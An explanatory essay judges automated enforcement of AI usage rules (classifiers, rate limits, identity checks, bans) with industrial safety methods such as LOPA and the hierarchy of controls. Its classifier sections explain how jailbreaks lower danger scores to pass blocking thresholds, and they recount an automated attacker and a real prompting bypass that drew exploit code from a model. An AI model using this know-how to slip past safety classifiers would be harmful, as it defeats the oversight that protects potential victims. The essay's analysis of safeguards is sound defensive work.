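# Automated enforcement of AI usage rules as an engineered safety control

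## Usage rules, the hierarchy of controls and risk-reduction credit

A usage rule is a provision in an AI provider's acceptable-use policy that forbids or limits some use of its model. Providers increasingly enforce these rules automatically, using rate limits, identity checks, account termination, and classifiers that screen requests and replies. Safety engineers in factories and chemical plants have long combined written rules with protective devices, and they judge the combination by two methods. The hierarchy of controls ranks safeguards by kind and places written rules near the bottom. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) assigns each safeguard a factor by which it lowers the expected frequency of an accident. Applying both methods to automated enforcement means deciding separately what kind of control it is and how much risk reduction anyone can justify claiming for it.

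### A rule against cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models includes a section headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems Without Authorization". It prohibits users from looking for or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission, breaking into systems or devices, writing malware or ransomware, and mounting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops working. The section took effect on 15 September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) attributes its addition to rapid progress in models that act as agents, and to the accompanying risk of malware and large-scale abuse.

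The rule covers everyone who submits inputs to a Claude product: subscribers to the app, developers who build on the API, customers who reach the model through a cloud provider, and those customers' users. It exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. The same request, such as one for a program that exploits a known flaw in a web server, can therefore be allowed or prohibited depending on whether the user has that permission, which the request may not mention.

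On its own, the written rule restrains only people who choose to obey it. A security consultant who lacks a client's consent may read it and stop, but a ransomware gang can accept the terms and send the request anyway. Anthropic also forbids users to jailbreak the model (prompt it in ways that get past its safeguards) or to return under another account after a ban. Those prohibitions have the same limit, since a person willing to write ransomware has little reason to respect a ban on jailbreaking.

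Any further force the policy has comes from how Anthropic responds to violations. Its Safeguards Team monitors use, and the company may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Real-time safeguards may also block a reply, though Anthropic says a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the policy. The blocks therefore do not match the policy exactly, and evaluating the policy's wording is not enough to determine how well they work.

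### The hierarchy of controls

The usual statement of the hierarchy is *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace safety. It ranks five kinds of control from generally most to least effective.

Elimination, the first rank, removes the hazard at its source, as when a plant changes its process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution, the second, replaces the hazard with something safer. A printer might switch from solvent-based to plant-based inks, for example. The employer has to check that the substitute does not bring new dangers. Both measures are easiest and cheapest to introduce while engineers are still designing a process, and can be the hardest to introduce once it is running.

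Engineering controls rank third. They leave the hazard in place but use barriers, ventilation or equipment changes to keep it from reaching people. Administrative controls rank fourth and change how people work through training, job rotation, rest breaks, adjusted line speeds, and limits on access to dangerous areas or machinery. Personal protective equipment, such as respirators, gloves and hard hats, ranks last.

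NIOSH bases this order on how much human effort each kind of control requires. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", while the lower-ranked controls need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. For example, a fume hood keeps drawing off vapour even when a worker has forgotten their training, but a respirator works only if the worker wears it.

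By this test, a usage rule on its own is an administrative control, and a weak one. Workers who follow a safety procedure usually protect their own bodies, which gives them some reason to comply. But a would-be attacker gives something up by following a rule against cyberattacks, and breaking it harms someone else.

According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the equipment's original design, stop the hazard at its source, need little action from the user, do not make the work harder, and prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. Preventing interference matters far more for AI usage rules than for workshop equipment. Workers who interfere with a control are mostly taking shortcuts and do not want to be hurt, whereas some AI users want the control to fail.

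The hierarchy helps a designer decide which controls to try first, but the lower-ranked ones still have uses. According to NIOSH, employers must provide protective equipment when other methods cannot bring an exposure down to a safe level, and administrative controls are useful until better ones are ready. The hierarchy cannot be used to estimate how often a barrier will fail, or how many accidents will remain after an employer has installed the barrier and trained the staff. Engineers need a calculation to find out whether a particular set of safeguards is enough.

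### Layer of protection analysis

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) reports that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, developed LOPA in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. Some firms used it to decide which accident scenarios deserved a full quantitative risk assessment, others to work out how reliable an automatic shutdown had to be. It spread through the British fuel industry after December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield in England, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. Specialists from the regulator and the industry then recommended LOPA for overfill protection at every such site.

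The method begins with one accident scenario and the events that could set it off, each with an estimated frequency per year. Between the initiating event and the harm stand the protection layers: devices, systems or actions that can stop the scenario. An occasion on which a layer has to work is a demand, and the chance that the layer does not do its job when a demand arrives is its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. For a single initiating event, the analyst multiplies:

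frequency of harm = frequency of cause × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

A layer's risk-reduction credit is 1 divided by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails one time in ten, so its credit is 10.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level control on a petrol tank fails 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, so that filling continues past the safe level. An alarm then sounds and an operator stops the transfer; this layer has a PFD of 0.1. If that does not happen, a separate automatic shut-off with a PFD of 0.01 closes a valve. The frequency of an overflow is

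0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or 1 in 10,000. Across 10,000 such tanks in one year, the control would fail on 1,000 of them. Operators would catch 900 of the failures, the shut-offs would catch 99 of the remaining 100, and one tank would overflow.

If the company's target is 1 in 100,000 a year, the result is ten times too high. The company can close the gap with a further layer whose PFD is 0.1, with a shut-off ten times as dependable, or with a level control that fails once a century. LOPA doesn't determine which of these to choose or what the target should be. Regulators and companies set the target on other grounds. The British guidance that followed Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), treats a scenario that would kill one person as broadly acceptable below 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that would kill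 between two and ten people as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. In general, the chance that both fail is the PFD of the first times the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If the alarm and the shut-off in the example rely on the same gauge, a gauge stuck at a low level disables both, and the second probability is close to 1, not 0.01. An analyst may then credit only one of them. The consultancy Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* describes crediting the layer with the higher PFD as the cautious choice. That would put the overflow frequency at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100 a year, and widen the gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000.

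Chambers, who works at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a fuller example, with figures typical of the studies that companies submit to HSE, though HSE does not endorse them for use elsewhere. A tank takes 50 deliveries a year from ships. It could overflow because the gauge sticks, staff connect the wrong tank or miscalculate the free space, the ship sends too much fuel, or the inlet valve fails open. For connecting the wrong tank, Chambers multiplies an error rate of 1 in 200 by the 50 deliveries and gets 0.25 errors a year. Three layers protect against an overflow: an alarm with a control-room operator's response, a level check by a second operator in the field, and an automatic high-level trip. Each has a PFD of 0.1. But when the cause is a stuck gauge, Chambers raises the alarm's PFD to 1, which means it gets no credit, because the alarm depends on that same gauge. A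 safeguard's credit therefore has to be assessed separately for each scenario.

The example also shows how much the required credit depends on counting all the causes. Chambers includes the chances of ignition and of the calm weather needed for a large vapour cloud, and sets a target of 1 in 10 million a year. The worst single cause requires one more safeguard with a credit of 60, while all five causes together require a credit of about 219. HSE had earlier reviewed a sample of real LOPA studies and found that companies had not identified initiating events comprehensively, so they may have underestimated how often their layers would have to act.

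Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits safeguards that are rarely called on. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008) is a national edition of the guidance part of IEC 61511, the international standard for instrumented safety systems in the process industries. It gives more than one demand a year as an example of frequent use. Above that level, the safeguard's failure rate is a better measure. A public AI service faces attempts at misuse far more often than once a year, so anyone who quotes a PFD for its safeguards must first define what counts as one demand.

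### What a layer needs before it earns credit

A LOPA analyst may not enter every safeguard in the multiplication. It has to qualify as an independent protection layer, which AIChE's *Process Safety Glossary* defines as a device, system or action able to stop the scenario without being impaired by the initiating event or by any other layer. The CCPS requires seven core attributes:

- Independence: the layer still works after the initiating event has happened and after the other credited layers have failed.
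- Functionality: the layer can stop the scenario under real operating conditions, and soon enough to matter.
- Integrity: the design and upkeep of the layer can reasonably deliver the risk reduction that the analyst claims for it.
- Reliability: the layer performs to its specification for a stated period under all relevant conditions.
- Auditability: people can inspect and test the layer to confirm that it still works, and they keep doing so. (AIChE's own wording is "Validated, Maintained and Audited".)
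- Access security: locks, passwords and procedures keep people from altering or disabling the layer by accident or without permission.
- Management of change: staff review, document and approve any modification before they make it.

Engineers do not find the list easy to apply. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), an AIChE congress paper, draws on more than fifteen years of LOPA work and reports that analysts, operators and installers are often confused about the attributes.

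The British fuel-storage guidance reduces the requirements to three: a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer needs ways to detect the approaching hazard, determine what to do, and act in time. A safeguard missing any of these can at most improve another layer. For example, a high-level alarm with its own sensor does not count as a layer until the site has also decided who responds and which valve or pump that person will shut off. The valve or pump is the final element, the part that acts. Under the guidance, occasional, ad hoc checks by staff also earn no credit.

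A written usage rule alone fails at the first of these steps. It has no detector and no final element, so in a LOPA its PFD would be 1 and it would receive no credit. It may still reduce the number of attempts by deterring people who would otherwise have drifted into misuse. An analyst would count that effect in the frequency of the cause, not as a protection layer.

Anthropic requires similar independence from its customers. If they let Claude operate dangerous machinery without a human approving each action, they must keep limits, such as those on speed, force and temperature, in the equipment itself or in a controller that does not depend on the model's output. A faulty instruction from the model then cannot also remove the limit that would have contained it.

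### Ceilings on credit

The industry caps the credit for some safeguards, whatever the analyst believes about them. A human response to an alarm normally earns no more than 10, equivalent to a PFD of 0.1. The Indian edition of the IEC guidance allows up to that figure only if the plant has documented the response and the operator has enough time to carry it out and will be trained in it. The British guidance adds that the alarm layer may not rely on whatever failed first. If an operator caused the problem by not stopping the transfer, the same operator's response to a later alarm may not count.

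Ordinary control systems face the same ceiling. A basic process control system keeps a plant in its normal operating state, while a safety system shuts the plant down. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), the Indian edition of the standard's requirements, requires a basic process control system's credit as a protection layer to be below 10 unless engineers have built it to the rules for safety systems. The later edition changes the wording slightly, to "less than or equal to 10", as read out by a member of the US standards committee on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. A company also cannot exceed this limit by routing many protective functions through one control system. The US Department of Energy's *FAQs for DOE-STD-1195-2011* (2015), which concern nuclear facilities other than reactors, count the whole control system as one independent layer at most.

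The ceiling reflects weak control over changes to ordinary control systems, not a finding that they perform badly. IEC 61511 also forbids analysts to assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The British guidance holds companies to that limit even where their own records look better, on the grounds that staff may make small changes to the system's hardware or software without the review that a safety system would receive. The analyst therefore cannot be sure that a good past record describes the system now running.

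A control can rank higher in the hierarchy than another and still receive the same credit in an assessment, as the three layers on Chambers's tank show. The field operator's check is a procedure that someone has to remember and carry out, and the alarm works only if a person responds. The high-level trip is fully an engineered control, with its own sensor, and acts without anyone's help. All three receive a PFD of 0.1. The trip gets no more credit than the two human layers because its builders did not follow IEC 61511.

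| Safeguard | Depends on a person to act? | Usual maximum credit |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule with no means of detection or action | Yes | None |
| Operator's response to an alarm | Yes | 10 |
| Protective function in an ordinary control system | No | 10 |
| Automatic trip not built to IEC 61511 | No | 10 |
| Safety function built to IEC 61511 | No | Up to 100,000, by demonstrated level |

Few plants approach the last figure. The IEC tells designers to avoid single safety functions in the most demanding class wherever they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Below that class, a credit of 100 or 1,000 still requires analysis of how the parts fail, regular testing and control over every modification. On the same terms, a provider that automated a usage rule would have a case for a credit of up to 10, but removing people from the process would not by itself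 justify more.

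## How classifiers, rate limits, identity checks and account termination work

AI providers' enforcement mechanisms follow the same three steps as an effective protection layer at a fuel depot: detection, decision and action. A classifier reads a conversation and can stop a reply. A rate limit tracks how much an account uses a model and blocks the excess. An identity check examines a document and a face before granting access. Account termination bans an account based on evidence from many conversations. Anthropic has described its versions in some detail, but other providers may build theirs differently.

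### What Fable 5's classifiers look for

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, such as organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. The main difference is a set of classifiers that block Fable 5's most dangerous uses. If the classifiers fail, members of the public can use abilities that Anthropic otherwise gives only to vetted partners.

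The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. They run alongside an older set that blocks harmful chemical and biological uses. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and published examples of each in mid-2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
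|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some false trips |

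These categories do not match the usage rule against unauthorised cyberattacks, because a classifier usually cannot detect whether the user has the system owner's permission. Anthropic accepts that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime mainly in who does the work and who authorised it, but it intends to block the whole category until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. A consultant whose client has agreed in writing to a test attack therefore complies with the policy but cannot use Fable 5 for the job.

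Some boundaries also depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, because it believes defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them. But it wants to block the discovery of flaws that only a top expert could otherwise find. The right decision about the same request can therefore change when another company releases a better model.

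The cybersecurity classifiers do not cover some other activities, including fraud that involves no malware and automated bypassing of captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Anyone assessing a classifier needs to know its scope first, because its detection rate for ransomware does not show how well it detects fraud.

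### From probe to block

Fable 5's safeguards detect harmful cyber use in two stages. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe uses these numbers to screen all of Fable 5's traffic for signs of misuse. Probes are usually very small models, and they add little work because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. Suspicious traffic then goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* says this classifier makes the final decision, but Anthropic says the decision also takes the probe's result into account.

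An example with invented figures shows why a designer would split the work. Suppose 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. The classifier then has to read about 20,000 exchanges instead of a million. If it confirms 95% of the harmful exchanges it reads and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 90 harmful exchanges and 1,000 harmless ones. The probe alone would have blocked about 20,000 harmless exchanges.

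Adding the classifier also lowers the number of harmful exchanges caught from 95 to 90, because in this example both stages have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it. The petrol tank's alarm and shut-off, by contrast, can each prevent an overflow when the other fails. In the real system, a strong signal from the probe might outweigh a doubtful one from the classifier, but an exchange that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. An assessor would therefore have to treat the two stages as parts of one layer.

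To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Internal automated attackers then generated more attacks, which Anthropic added to the training data over repeated rounds. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, running tools and code, because these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

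The ExploitBench benchmark gives some idea of how the classifiers perform on such tasks. In it, a model tries to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 five attempts at each vulnerability under two sets of conditions, making 410 runs of up to 300 turns. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them after an average of 27 turns, by which point the model had typically done some of the work. ExploitBench is designed to measure hacking ability, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would cope with someone who disguised the task.

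### The safety margin

A classifier's designers have to choose how dangerous a request must seem before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set this threshold low enough to also block requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

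Similarly, engineers set a tank's automatic shut-off to close the valve well before the petrol reaches the brim. The operator gives up some storage space to protect against a slow valve or an inaccurate gauge. The safety margin protects against a classifier's errors in the same way, but the provider gives up legitimate work instead of storage space.

The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and a request for working ransomware scores 80. An attacker finds a way of wording requests that lowers their scores by 20 points. The reworded request scores 60, so it gets past a classifier that blocks everything above 70 but not one that blocks everything above 40. With the lower threshold, the jailbreak unlocks only requests that originally scored between 40 and 60, which are less dangerous. A jailbreak that lowered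 scores by 50 points would get the ransomware request past either threshold.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks in a similar way. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within the safety margin, or ambiguous requests slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic classified the jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. These classifications depend on the company's own view of which blocked requests were probably harmless, so outsiders can't check them without knowing where the margin lies.

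At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and most sessions have nothing to do with hacking or biology, so it is not the false-alarm rate. Security professionals had a much worse experience. SC Media reported one researcher's complaint that even asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic's own categories list secure coding as benign.

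At first the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed it in August. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

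In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. People could now ask about laboratory results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. A provider can reduce mistaken blocks by raising the threshold for blocking, but this also lets more harmful requests through. It can also retrain the classifier to distinguish better between harmless and dangerous requests, which can allow more of the harmless ones without missing more of the dangerous ones. To tell how much each method contributed to the 85% drop, an assessor would also need the rates at which the old and new classifiers missed harmful requests.

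### Fallback to a weaker model

When a classifier triggers, the final element depends on how the person is using Fable 5. Anthropic's website and apps automatically send the request to the company's latest Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and notify the user. Developers who connect through the main programming interface get a refusal by default, with a code for the type of content involved. They can opt in to automatic fallback or write their own. In some other interfaces, fallback is automatic and developers cannot turn it off.

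When a request falls back to a weaker model instead of being refused, the user still gets whatever that model will provide, so the value of fallback as a safeguard depends on the gap between the two models. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 achieved an average of 10.75 of the 16 tracked steps and Opus 4.8 achieved 5.56.

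These figures measure the models' capabilities, not what the public can get from them. Anthropic directs professionals who want to use Opus 4.8 for dual-use security work to a separate verification programme. Still, because the two tests gave different results, no single factor describes how much fallback reduces an attacker's ability. The gap between the models can also shrink without any change to the classifier, because each improvement in the Opus line gives more help to someone whose request Fable 5 has blocked. By August, blocked biology requests were going to the newer Claude Opus 5.

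Anthropic originally planned a different response to requests about developing frontier AI models. According to the first version of Fable 5's system card, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic would make the model's answers less effective without telling the user, rather than have it refuse or fall back to another model. It could do this by altering the prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, or applying a small additional set of trained weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

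When a block is visible, an attacker learns at once that the request has failed and can change the wording and try again. Silent weakening withholds that feedback, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell an ordinary mistake from deliberate interference. They can't report false positives they don't know about, so the provider loses a way of finding its own errors. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to a fallback to Opus.

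Later versions of Fable kept the same general design. Anthropic built Fable 5.1, released in September, to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5, but it allows some vulnerability discovery. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

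### Rate limits

A rate limit tracks how much an account uses a system, usually in requests, money, or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). When the total reaches a ceiling, the system refuses or delays further requests, regardless of their content.

Providers use such caps for commercial reasons as well as for safety. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension in June, Anthropic let subscribers on most plans use up to half their weekly usage limit on it for a week, after which they had to use paid credits. Anthropic had staged subscribers' access at the model's launch because it expected very high demand. A cap meant to share out computing capacity also restricts attackers, but providers don't set its level with them in mind.

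A common design gives each account an allowance that refills at a steady rate. If a full allowance is B requests and it refills at r requests a minute, the most that an account can send in t minutes is

maximum requests = B + r × t.

If a rate limit allows 50 requests at once and refills at 50 a minute, an account could send up to 3,050 requests in an hour, 50 immediately and 3,000 as the allowance refills. An engineer can calculate this maximum in advance and test it by sending too many requests. Engineers can't calculate a classifier's results in the same way, because those depend on what people write.

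Spending caps are harder to translate into a limit on use. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a cap of $100 a day would have allowed at most 2 million output tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million, so the same cap allows 2.5 million. If a provider relied on this cap for safety, the lower price would have loosened the limit by a quarter, and the newer model may also accomplish more with each token.

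Whether a cap reduces harm depends on how the harm grows with use. Someone writing personalised scam messages to a million people needs many tokens, so halving their allowance roughly doubles the time the job takes. But a dangerous laboratory procedure may fit into a single reply, well within any cap that an ordinary customer would accept.

Caps on requests can also slow the search for a jailbreak, because attackers who work by trial and error need many attempts. In an internal test of Fable 5, for example, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and let it restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. A slower search would give the provider more time to notice the pattern. A cap would not help against someone who already had a working jailbreak and needed to use it only once.

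Most caps apply to an account or an organisation, not to a person. In the example above, someone with 100 accounts could send 305,000 requests in an hour. To limit what one person can do, a provider has to know which accounts belong to them.

### Identity checks

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check that the company is introducing for a few uses. Users may see a verification prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic does not list the capabilities or signs that trigger a check. This makes the check harder for attackers to avoid, but it also means outsiders cannot work out what share of risky use it covers.

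An outside firm, Persona Identities, carries out the verification. The user needs an original government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, a driving licence or a national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs or student cards. Requiring a physical document and a live selfie makes it harder to pass with a stolen image. The check normally takes less than five minutes.

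Identity-check software typically tests whether the document looks genuine and compares its photograph with the selfie. A blurred picture or an expired document can cause a failure, so users get several attempts. If all of them fail, users can ask Anthropic for help through a form. The final element is the decision to grant or withhold access, which comes before the user has sent the request that might cause harm.

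An identity check verifies who someone is but not what they plan to do, so a criminal with a valid passport and no history of abuse can pass, as can an accomplice who verifies an account and hands it over. The check is more useful against people who depend on having many accounts or staying anonymous. If a provider can recognise a document it has seen before, it can apply a cap or ban to a person instead of an account, and an attacker then needs a new identity, not just a new email address.

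An identity check does not necessarily establish other facts about a user, such as nationality. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A check can serve as a safeguard only if it verifies the fact the rule depends on for every user the rule covers.

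Persona, not Anthropic, stores the images of documents and faces. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal against a ban. Anthropic says it may still ban someone who has passed the check for repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, creating the account in an unsupported country, or being under 18. A document that shows a date of birth could provide the evidence that a user is under 18.

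### Account termination

A classifier that stops a reply can usually judge only the current conversation. When deciding whether to terminate an account, a provider can use everything it has recorded about the user, including earlier blocks and patterns of misuse that appear only across many requests. Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify such patterns.

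One source of evidence is Claude's assessment of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a score for how urgently a person should review the conversation. The method takes little extra computation because the system reuses stored results from processing the conversation instead of reading it again.

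With the alert threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of high-priority conversations. These percentages measure agreement with another automated system, so they do not count misuse that both missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

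Even a good detector produces too many mistaken flags for a flag alone to justify a ban. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that the detector flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. A priority score helps reviewers spend their time on the most serious cases, but they can catch only the cases it ranks near the top of the queue.

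A provider can also wait for several flags before it acts. Suppose a rule refers an account for suspension after three flags in a month. If each harmless conversation has a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake, someone who has 100 harmless conversations in a month has about an 8% chance of reaching the threshold. This assumes that mistakes are random, but they probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as security researchers and biologists, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. For these users, a second or third flag may add little new evidence, so a person who understands the work has to read what they asked.

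If the threshold is high, an attacker who knows or guesses that three flags lead to suspension can stop after two and move to another account. Anthropic refers to "repeated violations" without giving a number. The company can also respond to a doubtful violation with something milder than a ban.

After a ban, the system stops accepting requests from the account, but the user keeps every answer they have already received. Users who believe a ban was a mistake can log in to the banned account and fill in an appeal form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can then investigate why the account was disabled.

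Totals of bans and appeals can mislead as evidence that this process works. Anthropic also bans people for being too young or living in an unsupported country, so a total for all bans would overstate how much misuse the company had stopped. Appeals are an incomplete measure of mistakes, because many people who lose an account unfairly may open another one or go to a competitor without appealing. If a provider banned 1,000 accounts, received 40 appeals and reversed four bans, it would have reversed 10% of the appealed decisions and 0.4% of all bans, but the true share of wrongful bans could be higher than either figure.

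## Whether automation changes the kind of control

A ransomware gang can accept a usage policy and then ignore it, but a classifier that blocks a reply does not need the gang's agreement. On that basis one can argue that automated enforcement moves a usage rule up the hierarchy of controls:

1. A control is administrative if it works only when the person it regulates complies.
2. Automated enforcement stops the forbidden act whatever that person chooses.
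3. An enforced usage rule is therefore an engineered control.

A control that depends on the regulated person's compliance is administrative, but the argument has a gap because other features may also make a control administrative. A security guard patrolling a warehouse can stop thieves without their cooperation, yet the patrol is a procedure that a person carries out, and few engineers would call it an engineered control. The conclusion depends on a definition of an engineered control, and official bodies do not agree on one.

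### Official definitions

The definition that best supports classing automated enforcement as an engineered control comes from the chemical industry. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes an engineered control as a "specific hardware or software system" that keeps a process within safe limits, shuts it down after an upset, or reduces people's exposure to the effects. A classifier is a software system, and if misuse counts as an upset, blocking a reply is a small shutdown. AIChE describes administrative controls as procedures, such as work permits and approvals for bypassing a safety device.

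Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Regulations* (2024) support the opposite view, because they require an engineering control to be "physical in nature". The automatic shut-off on a petrol tank qualifies because it works through a valve, but blocking a reply involves nothing physical except the servers that run the whole service. On a strict reading, the classifier would be an administrative control, a category that covers any other process or procedure for reducing risk, apart from protective equipment. But the drafters were writing for workplaces, where most hazards are also physical. Requiring a physical barrier against ransomware makes little sense, because ransomware is software.

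American sources differ even on how to classify a smoke detector. OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from the US workplace safety regulator, lists smoke detectors, reversing alarms and computer messages as administrative controls because they give workers information. The trade site SAFTENG explains in *Are Mechanical Controls Considered Administrative Controls?* that the US rules on preventing chemical accidents define administrative controls as "written procedural mechanisms", which would exclude a smoke detector. AIChE's wording would arguably make it an engineered control, since it is hardware that reduces people's exposure to a fire.

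OSHA's lists are the most useful for AI enforcement because they separate two kinds of automatic device. A smoke detector detects smoke automatically, but it protects people only if they hear it and leave. An interlock, which OSHA lists as an engineering control, both detects and acts automatically, cutting a machine's power when a worker opens the cover. Primatech similarly reserves the term "automated safeguard" for engineered safeguards that act without human intervention, such as a relief valve.

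Under a better test, a control is engineered if a device or design feature itself prevents or limits the harm, without relying on the exposed or regulated person to comply. The security guard fails this test because a guard is not a device, and the smoke detector fails because it only gives a warning. A classifier can pass if it blocks replies, but not if it only alerts the provider's staff.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers how to address safety in international standards, has a shorter hierarchy that leads to a similar result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies this hierarchy to the most capable AI systems. Inherently safe design comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for use. A usage policy is information for use and a blocking classifier resembles a guard, so automation would move the control up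 one step. The guide ranks guards below safe design because even a well-made guard can fail, and people can defeat it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should justify claims that an AI system is safe, treats guardrails as a way to reduce risks that developers cannot eliminate. It compares them to protective equipment for nuclear workers who handle a harmful chemical, which NIOSH ranks last among its five kinds of control. But the paper distinguishes only between eliminating a hazard and reducing its risk, so the comparison doesn't settle where guardrails belong in NIOSH's ranking. Protective equipment also works only if the people in danger wear it, whereas a classifier can block a cyberattack without any action by the victims.

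### What still depends on people

A classifier stops only what it recognises, so it is too strong to say that it stops an act "whatever that person chooses". Recognition depends partly on wording, which the user chooses. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The classifiers would normally have blocked this behaviour. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and considered the work routine defence, so the bypass probably gave attackers little help.

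A classifier that skilled users can evade is better described as a weak engineering control than as an administrative control such as a written rule. People defeat physical devices too. For example, a worker may tape down the switch on an interlock so that the machine runs with its cover open, but the disabled interlock is still an engineering control. NIOSH describes preventing users from interfering with a control as a feature of the most effective engineering controls, not as a requirement for all of them.

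Staff are also involved throughout. Anthropic's staff set the blocking threshold and decide which organisations may use Mythos 5. After Amazon's report, they trained a new classifier to block the technique, and Anthropic accepted that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. These safeguards would not count as engineered controls if such controls had to work without any human effort.

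Like automated enforcement, industrial engineering controls depend on human work. Ventilation that draws fumes away from a workbench is an engineering control, but OSHA points out that it needs training, inspections and preventive maintenance, all of which are administrative. Whether an automated system counts as an engineering control depends on when people do their part. A threshold that staff set last month can block a request tonight while they are asleep. But if the system only queues a suspicious conversation for review, nothing happens until a reviewer reads it.

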